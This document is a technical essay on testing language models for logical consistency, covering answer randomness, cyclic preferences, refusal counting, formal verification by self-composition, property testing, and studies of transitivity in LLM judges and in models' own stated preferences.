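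Language models usually choose their words at random, with more probable words chosen more often. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), Claude 4.7 said in one run that the web protocol HTTPS guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. A model that behaves like this doesn't assign a single answer to each question, so it is not a function. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as "the model's answer" before applying a requirement to it.

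One choice is *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Even this is not perfectly repeatable. Computers round when they add numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and servers change that order depending on how many requests they process together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the reply of the model Qwen3-8B changed from the 58th token on when the server processed eight copies of a prompt together instead of one.

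Servers can avoid this variation, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that doing so slows them down noticeably. Users can't control the randomness of some models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini. Greedy decoding also tests only one answer per question, while users with ordinary settings may get other answers.

Another option is to ask each question several times and keep the most common answer, or the median if the answers are numbers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used the most common of ten answers. Answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly varied between runs, but those from GPT-5.4-mini varied more, and its most common answer could change from one set of runs to the next.

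Repeating the questions also shows whether a violation happened by chance. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 tests that had failed on the first run. Over ten runs, including the first, 62% failed at least six times and 28% failed every time. They didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which might have failed on another try.

### Majority answers can cycle

Consistent voters can produce a cyclic majority, and so can consistent runs of one model. Suppose a tester asks a model 30 times to rank three drafts of a letter, A, B and C (own example):

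| Ranking, best first | Runs | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total in favor | 30 | 20 | 22 | 18 |

Each of the three results holds in a majority of the 30 runs, so the majority answers form a cyclic triple, an instance of the Condorcet paradox.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if several voters each rank the items at random, the chance of this paradox, a cycle among the majority preferences, approaches 100% as the number of items grows. Rankings from repeated runs of one model are usually far more alike than random rankings, so this result doesn't predict how often majority answers will cycle in practice.

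*TAME* (2026) describes what such a cycle can do to a program that keeps replacing its current version with a better one. Three versions, A, B and C, get these scores in three categories:

| Category | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

B beats A in two of the three categories, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. A program that accepts any version that beats the current one in most categories can therefore cycle from A to B to C and back to A forever. All three versions have the same average, so a program that accepts only a higher average would keep its current version.

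Instead of using majority answers, a tester can state a requirement on the distribution of answers. Any ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". So if every run follows some ranking, the shares of runs in which each statement holds add up to at most 200% (own derivation). In the example the shares are about 67%, 73% and 60%, exactly 200% in total. If each share were 90%, the total would be 270%, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

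This test also works when the tester asks the three comparisons in separate sessions and can't tell which answers belong together. But the shares are estimates that could change with more runs, like the mean response time of a service. This requirement is therefore not a k-safety property, and the tester has to judge violations statistically.

### Refusals, ties and tolerances

Models also answer "unknown" or refuse to answer, and requirements written for "yes" and "no" don't cover these replies. Gu and Chen's rule for negation is that if the answer to a claim is "cannot be determined", the answer to its negation must be the same. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule.

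A model can satisfy this rule by answering "unknown" to everything. Huang and colleagues gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. Under a strict prompt that allowed no written reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" in 41.5% of the cases where the premises settled the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.6%.

*Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) found the same problem in small models. It compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, which avoids random sampling, and counted the answer as "uncertain" when the two were close. Qwen2.5-3B almost never contradicted itself, but it gave a definite answer to only 7.4% of the questions. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of definite answers.

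Implication needs its own rule for "unknown" answers. Suppose a model accepts that the bridge is closed and that the bus takes a detour if the bridge is closed, but answers "unknown" when asked whether the bus takes a detour. The model has failed to accept a consequence of its claims but hasn't denied it. A tester may or may not count this as a violation, and the prompt should explain what "unknown" means. *Not What You Meant* (2026), for example, uses a prompt in which a claim is undefined if it depends on an undefined claim and has no other support.

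How the tester counts refusals can change the violation rate a lot. Suppose 20 of 100 tuples contain a refusal and 8 of the other 80 break the requirement. The violation rate is 10% if the tester leaves out the incomplete tuples, 8% if they count as passed and 28% if they count as failed. Choosing the rule before collecting the answers prevents the tester from picking the most convenient figure. The software must also recognize refusals. In the question-answering tests by Cho and colleagues, 31% of the false alarms occurred because a program did not match "unknown" with another reply that meant the same.

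Treating close scores as ties can create an inconsistency that the scores themselves don't have. Suppose a judge scores three essays 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and the tester counts differences below 0.5 as ties. The first essay ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first. This breaks the rule that tied items must compare in the same way with every other item. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which combines several measures of model quality by majority vote, treats near-ties as abstentions instead.

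Stated probabilities need a tolerance too. Fluri and colleagues counted deviations above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, as strong violations. To see how many of these were due to chance, they asked GPT models the same question four times. Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

A fixed tolerance in percentage points is too lenient near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model assigns 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, and assigns 89% to another claim and 1% to its negation. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points. But in the second pair, the first answer implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the claim, while the second implies 99 to 1. The tolerance that Paleka and colleagues use is therefore stricter near both ends of the scale.

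## What can be proved and what a clean test run shows

A test harness runs a model on particular triples, so a clean run doesn't show that the model is consistent on any others. A proof would cover every triple. Researchers can produce such proofs for ordinary programs and small neural networks, but not for language models.

### Running copies side by side

*Self-composition* uses the fact that a k-safety property of one program is an ordinary safety property of k copies. The verifier makes k copies of the code, gives each copy its own variables, and adds one assertion about the outputs. For a comparator that returns a positive number when its first item ranks higher, the program for transitivity looks like this:

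```
r1 = compare(a, b)
r2 = compare(b, c)
r3 = compare(a, c)
assert r3 > 0 if (r1 > 0 and r2 > 0) else True
```

A tester would run this program on sampled values of a, b and c, while a verifier tries to prove that the assertion holds for all values. Beutner and Finkbeiner explain that the method can't handle requirements that a certain run exist.

The verifier's work grows quickly with k. If a program can take 10 paths, three copies can take 10³ = 1,000 combinations. The order in which the verifier steps through the copies also matters. If it finishes the first copy before starting the second, it needs a complete description of what the first one computed, whereas a simple fact such as "both counters are equal" may be enough if it runs their loops in step.

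Sousa and Dillig compared plain self-composition with their own tool, Descartes, on Java methods that compare objects. Descartes runs loops in step and skips impossible combinations. Plain self-composition failed to verify 52% of the correct methods and took about 20 times as long as Descartes on the rest. Descartes checked 34 comparators from programmers' forums in an average of 1.21 seconds each. It proved all the correct ones and found a broken rule in every faulty one. It also verified 52 of 62 methods from widely used projects such as Android. Of the other ten, five had real bugs and five were false alarms. So transitivity, which involves three copies of the program, can be proved for ordinary code.

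### Proofs about neural networks

Self-composition also works for neural networks, because a verifier can duplicate a network's fixed sequence of calculations. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) used two copies to check, among other requirements, that two similar inputs get the same classification. Without further conditions, almost any useful network would violate this requirement, because two nearly identical inputs can lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes. They therefore apply it only if the network is confident about at least one of the inputs.

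Their networks had at most 50 neurons. The team checked whether changing only a person's ethnicity could change a confident prediction by a network that predicts reoffending. At a confidence threshold of 99%, the tool found a counterexample in 26 seconds. At 99.9%, it proved in 171 minutes that none exists. The tool approximates the network's confidence, and the counterexample's real confidence was 96.9%. The method therefore couldn't determine whether there are counterexamples with confidence between 96.9% and 99.9%. A network that is never confident would also pass this test, even if its predictions depended on ethnicity.

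Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, give a format for any number of copies. One small auxiliary network generates the related inputs, and another checks the outputs. Their examples, such as monotonicity, compare two inputs, but transitivity fits too (own derivation). The first auxiliary network turns items a, b and c into the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c). If s(a, b) is positive when a beats b, the second one checks that

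$$\max\bigl(-s(a,b),\,-s(b,c),\,s(a,c)\bigr)\ge 0.$$

Apart from ties, this fails only if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A second expression with the signs reversed covers the opposite cycle.

The most recent progress also concerns two copies of a network. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verify that a small change in the input can't change the output by more than a set amount. For each neuron, their tool, SABRE, calculates a range that must contain the difference between its values in the two copies. If the output's range is too wide, SABRE splits the problem into two cases, based on whether one neuron's difference is positive or negative, and calculates narrower ranges for each.

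The evaluation covered 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. An earlier tool, RaVeN, solved 115 of them and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 61% unsolved. For the image networks, each problem covered only slight variations of one picture, in which no pixel differed from the original by more than 12/256 of the full brightness range.

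Verifiers can in principle handle more than two runs of a network. RABBit, for example, deals with universal adversarial perturbations, where a single change has to fool a network on many inputs at once. But none of these papers proves transitivity for a trained network that compares items in pairs. Size alone wouldn't prevent such a proof for a small network, since three copies of a 50-neuron network have 150 neurons, fewer than one copy of the smallest network in SABRE's tests. There may be little demand for such proofs, because a network that scores each item separately and then compares the scores is transitive by design.

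Consistency requirements on a language model have to be tested, because proving them is impractical. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifying common types of network is NP-complete even for requirements on a single run, and networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. A language model applies its network to every token of the prompt and the reply, so to prove transitivity, a verifier would have to track each neuron at each token in three copies of the network, for every possible prompt.

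### How much a clean run rules out

With 100 items, a tester can ask about all 4,950 pairs and have a program check all 161,700 triples. This determines whether the collected answers fit a ranking, so the tester needs no statistics. But 10,000 items have about 50 million pairs, so the tester has to sample.

Suppose a share p of all the triples is cyclic, and the tester draws n triples at random. The chance that none of them is cyclic is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

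$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 3,000 independent triples contain no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, such a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time. It takes 9,000 answers, and a limit of 0.01% takes 90,000.

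A smaller test can miss rare violations. The chess engine Leela's large contradictions affected about 0.09% of positions, so a random sample of 3,000 positions would have had about a 7% chance of missing all of them.

The rule requires independent triples. If a tester picks 28 items and asks about all 378 pairs, the answers form 3,276 triples. But these triples share items and answers, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separately drawn triples.

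Suppose a model can't read the language of 1% of the items in a large pool, and picks a winner at random in any comparison that involves one of them (own example). A triple with such an item is cyclic a quarter of the time, so the overall violation rate is about 0.7%. A random set of 28 items has a 75% chance of containing no such item, in which case all 3,276 of its triples are clean. With 3,000 separately drawn triples, a tester would expect about 22 violations. A cautious tester with only 28 items could count just nine triples that have no item in common, but even if all nine are clean, they only limit the rate to about 28%.

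The limit also applies only to the pool that the tester sampled from. A clean run on customer emails is no evidence about poems. Even within the pool, the rate is an average, so a model with a 0.1% violation rate overall could have a 10% rate in one kind of triple that makes up 1% of the pool. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% also doesn't show that the model meets the requirement, which allows no violations.

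### Searching for violations on purpose

Random sampling estimates how common violations are. An adversarial search tries to find one, however rare it is.

Suppose a tester can read the probability that a model picks one text over another. The model picks A over B with 95% probability, B over C with 90%, and C over A with 5%. These preferences would form a cycle only if all three probabilities were above 50%. A search program could make small edits to the three texts, keep each edit that raises the lowest probability, and continue until it finds a cycle or runs out of time (own example).

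A single confirmed violation proves that the model doesn't always meet the requirement. But the share of violations among the triples a search visits doesn't measure the model's overall violation rate, because the program chose those triples for being close to a cycle. The tester also has to confirm that the edited questions still have the intended relation.

A failed search is weak evidence of consistency. Sousa and Dillig tried to find the bug in the poker comparator with a tool that systematically explores a program's paths, but the tool ran out of time before finding it.

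### When random triples certify a whole function

For some requirements, a sample of triples does show something about the whole function. The classic example is the linearity test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published in 1993. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls it the unofficial beginning of property testing, the study of how to tell from a few queries whether an object has a property or is far from having it.

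The test applies to a function f that takes a string of bits and returns one bit. Addition here works bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 101 + 011 = 110. The function is *linear* if

$$f(x)+f(y)=f(x+y)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

A linear function f adds up a fixed selection of its input's bits, modulo 2. The test picks x and y at random, evaluates f at x, y and x + y, and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), with all addition modulo 2. A linear function always passes.

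Here is a small example. The linear rule adds the first and third bits, and f follows it except at 111 (own example):

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The test fails for x = 101 and y = 010, because f(x) + f(y) is 0 but f(111) is 1. It fails for 18 of the 64 possible choices of x and y. That is more than a quarter of the tests, even though only one of the eight values is wrong, because the wrong value can appear as f(x), f(y) or f(x + y).

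The other values can also be used to repair the wrong one, through a method called *self-correction*. To find the correct value at 111, the method calculates f(111 + r) + f(r) for a random string r. With r = 001, this is f(110) + f(001) = 1 + 1 = 0, which is correct. Six of the eight choices of r give the correct value. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves that if f differs from a linear function on a share ε of the inputs, self-correction gives the linear function's value at any input with probability at least 1 − 2ε. In the example, ε is 1/8, and the success rate equals this bound, 1 − 2/8 = 75%.

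The central theorem is that only functions close to a linear one pass most tests. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) explains that self-correction is also the key to the proof. Suppose 0.1% of all possible tests fail. For each input x, let g(x) be the most common value of f(x + r) + f(r) over all strings r.

1. **The votes are nearly unanimous.** *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that if a share ε of the tests fails, the winner gets at least about 1 − 4ε of the votes, here 99.6%. The reason is that the votes of r and s can differ only if f(x + r) + f(x + s) or f(r) + f(s) differs from f(r + s). Both are ordinary tests of random inputs, and such tests rarely fail.
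2. **f and g rarely differ.** If f(x) isn't g(x), nearly all the votes contradict f(x). Each contradiction is a failed test of x + r and r. This can therefore be the case for only about 0.1% of the inputs.
3. **g is exactly linear.** For any x and y, pick r and s at random. The votes f(x + r) + f(r), f(y + s) + f(s) and f(x + y + r + s) + f(r + s) each match g with a probability of at least 99.6%. The tests of x + r with y + s, and of r with s, each pass with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that any of these five conditions fails is at most 1.4%, so some r and s satisfy all five. Combining them gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), which doesn't depend on r or s.

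Together with the rule of three, this implies that if 3,000 random tests all pass, then with 95% confidence f agrees with some linear function on about 99.9% of its inputs. This holds even for 100-bit inputs, of which there are more than 10³⁰. The tests don't show whether that linear function is the intended one.

*Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) reports that the test works for functions between any two finite groups, not just for functions on bits. A finite group is a finite set with a suitable form of addition.

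### Cyclic triples in a tournament

A *tournament* is a set of comparisons, one for each pair of items, in which every comparison has a winner. In *Unavoidable patterns*, Fox and Sudakov (2008) prove a result about tournaments that resembles the linearity theorem. For some constant c > 0, every tournament on n items that needs at least εn² comparisons reversed to fit a ranking contains at least cε²n³ cyclic triples. A tournament far from every ranking therefore contains many cyclic triples, and checking random triples will eventually find one.

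The constant matters in practice. Fox and Sudakov did not seriously try to optimize it, and their proof gives c = 1/729 (own derivation). They show that a tournament with t cyclic triples needs at most 27√(nt) reversals to become a ranking. If 0.1% of the triples are cyclic, this limit is about 0.35n². But reversing at most half of the comparisons is always enough, and half is less than 0.25n². So with this constant, 3,000 clean triples give no useful limit on the distance to a ranking.

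An example built on their construction shows that even the best possible constant would leave a gap. Suppose a judge compares 900 drafts, 60 at each of 15 quality levels, and always prefers the draft from the higher level. Each level has 20 formal, 20 casual and 20 technical drafts. Within a level, the judge prefers formal to casual, casual to technical, and technical to formal, and it ranks drafts of the same style consistently.

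Each level contains 20³ = 8,000 cyclic triples, so the total is 120,000, or 0.1% of all triples. But at least 6,000 of the 404,550 comparisons (1.5%) would have to change to make the answers fit a ranking. A random sample of 3,000 triples has about a 5% chance of containing no cyclic triples.

The inconsistency is concentrated within the levels. *Large unavoidable subtournaments* (2015) refines the original bound and shows that this is typical of tournaments with few cycles. A tournament that is ε-far from every ranking either contains many more cyclic triples than the original bound requires or has a smaller group of items that is 2ε-far. A tester who knows how the items group together should therefore sample triples within groups as well as across the whole set.

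These results depend on having every comparison. *The Removal Lemma for Tournaments* (Fox, Gishboliner and colleagues, 2017) contrasts tournaments with sets of comparisons that leave out some pairs. If pairs are missing and removing all cyclic triples would take at least εn² changes, the guaranteed number of such triples falls faster than any fixed power of ε as ε gets smaller.

### Why open-ended questions lack such guarantees

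In the linearity test, the sum of two inputs is always another valid input. If x and y are uniformly random, x + y is too, so every input is equally likely to appear in each of the three positions. Each input also takes part in a huge number of tests, and the function's values at other inputs determine what its value at that input should be.

Comparisons have only part of this structure. A tester can compare any two items, and random triples cover all pairs equally, but other answers don't always determine a given comparison. If A beats C and C beats B, then A should beat B, but if C beats both A and B, then A and B could be in either order.

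Open-ended claims have even less structure, since there is no uniform distribution over all the claims someone might ask about. Combining two random claims also produces a different kind of claim, because "P and Q" is longer than either claim alone and often pairs unrelated subjects. Conjunctions are therefore less common among a tester's original claims than x + y is among bit strings.

Property testing can partly handle domains that have no uniform distribution, such as the real numbers. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* defines a distribution-free tester as one that measures distance under any distribution it can sample from, even an unknown one. But such a tester can also query the function at any point it chooses, and linearity relates the values at different points. No similar rule recovers the right answer to "Will this bridge close next year?" from the answers to two randomly chosen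 claims. Finding no violations in a sample of implications therefore limits the violation rate among tuples built in the same way, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are close to a fully consistent set.

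## Testing comparisons for transitivity

To test transitivity, the tester first asks the model to compare every pair of items. The tester should ask about each pair twice, once in each order, because some models favor whichever item comes first or last in the prompt. Five drafts of a letter make ten pairs, so they take 20 questions, and 100 drafts take 9,900.

### Counting cyclic triples

Once every pair has a winner, the tester can count the cyclic triples from the number of wins alone. If item i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples among n items is

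$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The first term is the total number of triples. A triple that fits a ranking has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with sᵢ wins beats the other two in one triple for each pair of items it beats. The sum therefore counts the triples that fit a ranking, and the rest are cyclic.

Suppose a judge compares five drafts (own example):

| Draft | Beats | Wins | Triples in which it beats both others |
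|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the ten triples fit a ranking, and the other three are cyclic. According to Pokharel and colleagues, n items can have at most n(n² − 1)/24 cyclic triples if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even, so five items can have at most five.

A judge that flips a coin for each comparison produces cycles in 25% of triples on average, because two of the eight possible answer patterns for a triple are cycles. That would be 2.5 of the ten triples, fewer than this judge's three, even though only one of this judge's answers is out of place. If A had beaten E, the answers would fit the order A, B, C, D, E. Because E's win over A spans the whole order, each of the three drafts in between completes a cycle. If the judge had instead reversed two neighbors, such as D and E, there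 would be no cycles.

Five items are also too few to rule out guessing. A judge that flips a coin for each comparison produces no cycles in 12% of five-item tests and three or more in 53% (own derivation). With eight items, it produces no cycles in only about one in 6,700 tests.

Researchers often report the *coefficient of consistency*, which Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940. It equals 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the maximum possible number, here 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For large sets it is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of cyclic triples, so answers chosen by coin flip score close to 0.

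If there are too many pairs to ask about, the tester can pick pairs at random and count only the triples whose three pairs were all picked. Pokharel and colleagues did this with 40% of the pairs, which leaves about 6% of the triples (0.4³). The share of cyclic triples among these triples is an unbiased estimate of the share in the full set.

### When the order decides the answer

A model that always picks the first item listed shows why it matters to test each pair in both orders (own example). If the tester lists every pair alphabetically, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. These answers form a consistent ranking even though the model's choices don't depend on the items. If the tester instead chooses the order of each pair at random, each result is random, and on average 25% of triples form cycles.

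Asking in both orders reveals that a model always picks the option in the same position only if the tester looks at the two answers separately. Averaging them gives every pair 50%, which looks like indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this pattern a position lock. Claude Opus showed almost no overall preference on eight questions of taste, such as which café name is better, and the score alone couldn't show whether it was indifferent or locked to a position.

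The tester should therefore report how many pairs get a different winner when the order of the two options is swapped. The tester can count these pairs as ties, but then the formula above no longer applies, and a program has to check each triple directly.

This problem is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, showed almost none. But in *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell a sound machine-learning experiment from a copy with a planted flaw, and order effects appeared again. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible, even though it usually identified the flaw when it chose correctly.

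### A graded measure

Counting cycles treats a near-tie like a firm preference. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 51% probability. This is a cycle, but tiny changes in the probabilities would remove it. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how far the probabilities are from a pattern without cycles.

They use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each item a strength γ and sets the probability that A beats B to

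$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma_A-\gamma_B)}}.$$

In this model, the odds multiply. If A beats B with 80% probability, its odds are 4 to 1. If B also beats C with odds of 4 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Any two comparisons in a triple predict the third.

Xu and colleagues compare each observed probability with the prediction from the other two. They measure the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and increases as they become more different. They call the average of the three gaps the *soft non-transitivity deviation*.

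Three cases show what it adds (own examples):

| Case | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle? | Predictions, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | 51% | 51% | 49% | Yes | 48%, 48%, 52% |
| Weak final preference | 80% | 80% | 60% | No | 27%, 27%, 94% |
| Equal confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | No | 50%, 50%, 99% |

The near-ties get a small deviation even though they form a cycle, and the weak final preference gets a large one without a cycle. In the last case, a judge that follows a ranking with 90% confidence in every comparison gets a large deviation, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts more confidence when items are further apart. A large deviation can therefore reflect either a contradiction or an unusual pattern of confidence, so the measure should accompany the cycle count and not replace it.

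### How often judges produce cycles

Xu and colleagues tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares different models' replies to the same instruction. They chose four sets of three competing models. For each instruction, each judge compared a set's three replies in pairs, twice in each order, and the team averaged that judge's probabilities. The table shows the share of instructions on which each judge's preferences were non-transitive.

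| Gap between the best and middle competitor | Gap between the middle and weakest competitor | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three competitors were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the rate expected from coin flips throughout. On more than 96% of the instructions, the order of the replies changed its verdict in at least one of the three comparisons.

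Position bias didn't cause all the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on instructions where every comparison had the same winner in both orders. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse.

Both judges are old by now. Three studies from 2026 tested newer ones, although mostly small or inexpensive models.

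Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had language models compare long answers to open questions. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, but all three agreed with human preferences about equally often, in 68% to 69% of comparisons.

Their rates may not be directly comparable with others, because they call a triple untestable if one item wins both of its comparisons. The last comparison then can't create a cycle. Suppose the judge compares A with B, then B with C, and the tester discards the triple if B wins both. A coin-flipping judge would then produce cycles in a third of the remaining triples, instead of a quarter of all triples (own derivation).

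Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, examined how cycles are distributed across documents. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples per document. On coherence, the overall rates of cyclic triples were low, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and they conclude that low averages hide widespread inconsistency.

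Part of this follows from the number of triples. Even a 1% rate means about one cycle for every two documents. The last column shows how many documents would have a cycle if each triple had the same independent chance of being cyclic (own derivation):

| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle | Expected if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% |
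| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% |

Llama's cycles are spread almost evenly across documents, while Mistral's are concentrated in fewer of them. In Mistral's worst document, 17 of the 56 triples (30%) were cyclic, more than coin flips would produce on average. That document contains about a quarter of all Mistral's cycles. Mistral's average of 4.1% is therefore a poor guide to how well it judged any particular document.

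Pokharel and colleagues used three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, in their study of emergency patients and homeless households. The models' coefficients of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which means that about 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic (own derivation).

Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed most closely when the team repeated the whole procedure with a new sample of pairs. A tester who wants a stable ranking therefore has to measure both the number of cycles and the agreement between repeated runs.

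Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as they included more people. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced strengths, they note, the share falls quickly because most items are far apart. But they drew their smaller groups at random from the full set. A random triple from a random group is also a random triple from the full set, so the expected share would stay constant for any judge (own derivation). The result supports estimating the cycle rate from a small random group, but it doesn't show that these judges differ from the Bradley-Terry model.

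### What averaging hides

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no three of the 20 competing models still formed a cycle, but smaller deviations from consistency remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own replies won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should then also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

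Clean averages don't show that the individual answers were consistent, because cycles in opposite directions can cancel out (own example):

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Second instruction | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, B, C |

Wasson, Song and colleagues found this effect in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. They wrote six versions of the questions with different levels of severity and asked each in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in total.

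They read each model's probabilities for its first token, so the models could not reason before answering. They then applied three tests to each set:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking matched the more probable answer to every question.
- In 8 sets, a ranking did so with at least 90% probability on every question.
- In 13 sets, a mixture of rankings could have produced the probabilities.

The first result is far better than chance, because coin flips on all 21 pairs of principles would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time (own derivation). But reversing the order of the acts changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok rated physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

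After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clean ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the 12 individual sets, so the averages alone would misrepresent how these models ranked the violations in any single set.

Chawla and colleagues proposed that a model's cycles come from several coherent orderings. Most of the 60 sets failed the mixture test, which combines the 200% limit on the sum of the three shares in a possible cycle with further conditions for sets of more than five items. This counts against the proposal for these five models, although Chawla and colleagues studied other models and fitted a statistical model that allows for imprecision.

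### Models' own preferences

The same test applies when a model chooses between outcomes for itself instead of judging someone's work. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest. The choices of large models also fit well with *utilities*, numbers that represent how much a model values each outcome. Because choices vary, the method gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of one number.

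In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices more realistic by requiring models to do the task they picked. Across 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which question to answer (a correlation of −0.67).

Part of this trend comes from position bias in weaker models. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for a set of professional tasks. The second figure could easily be due to chance. They prefer the unfiltered results, because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for someone who relies on the models' choices, but a decline in position bias does not show that more capable models have more coherent values.

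In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute that models' values are coherent. They argue that fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should prefer an improved version of A, called A+, to B. If it prefers A to B and A+ to A, but B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

One test used ladders, each made by writing seven versions of an outcome from *Utility Engineering*, from least to most desirable. People and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 were kept. Models then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order of presentation. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better version over it less often than a worse one.

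| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, while size did not help consistently. But this test is stricter than transitivity. If a model chooses one version in 11 of 20 trials and the next better one in 10, it fails, although neither result shows a clear preference for the alternative, so the failure rates can't be compared with the cycle rates below 1% in *Utility Engineering*. The two findings are compatible, because a model can rank a fixed list well and still respond erratically to small changes in the items.

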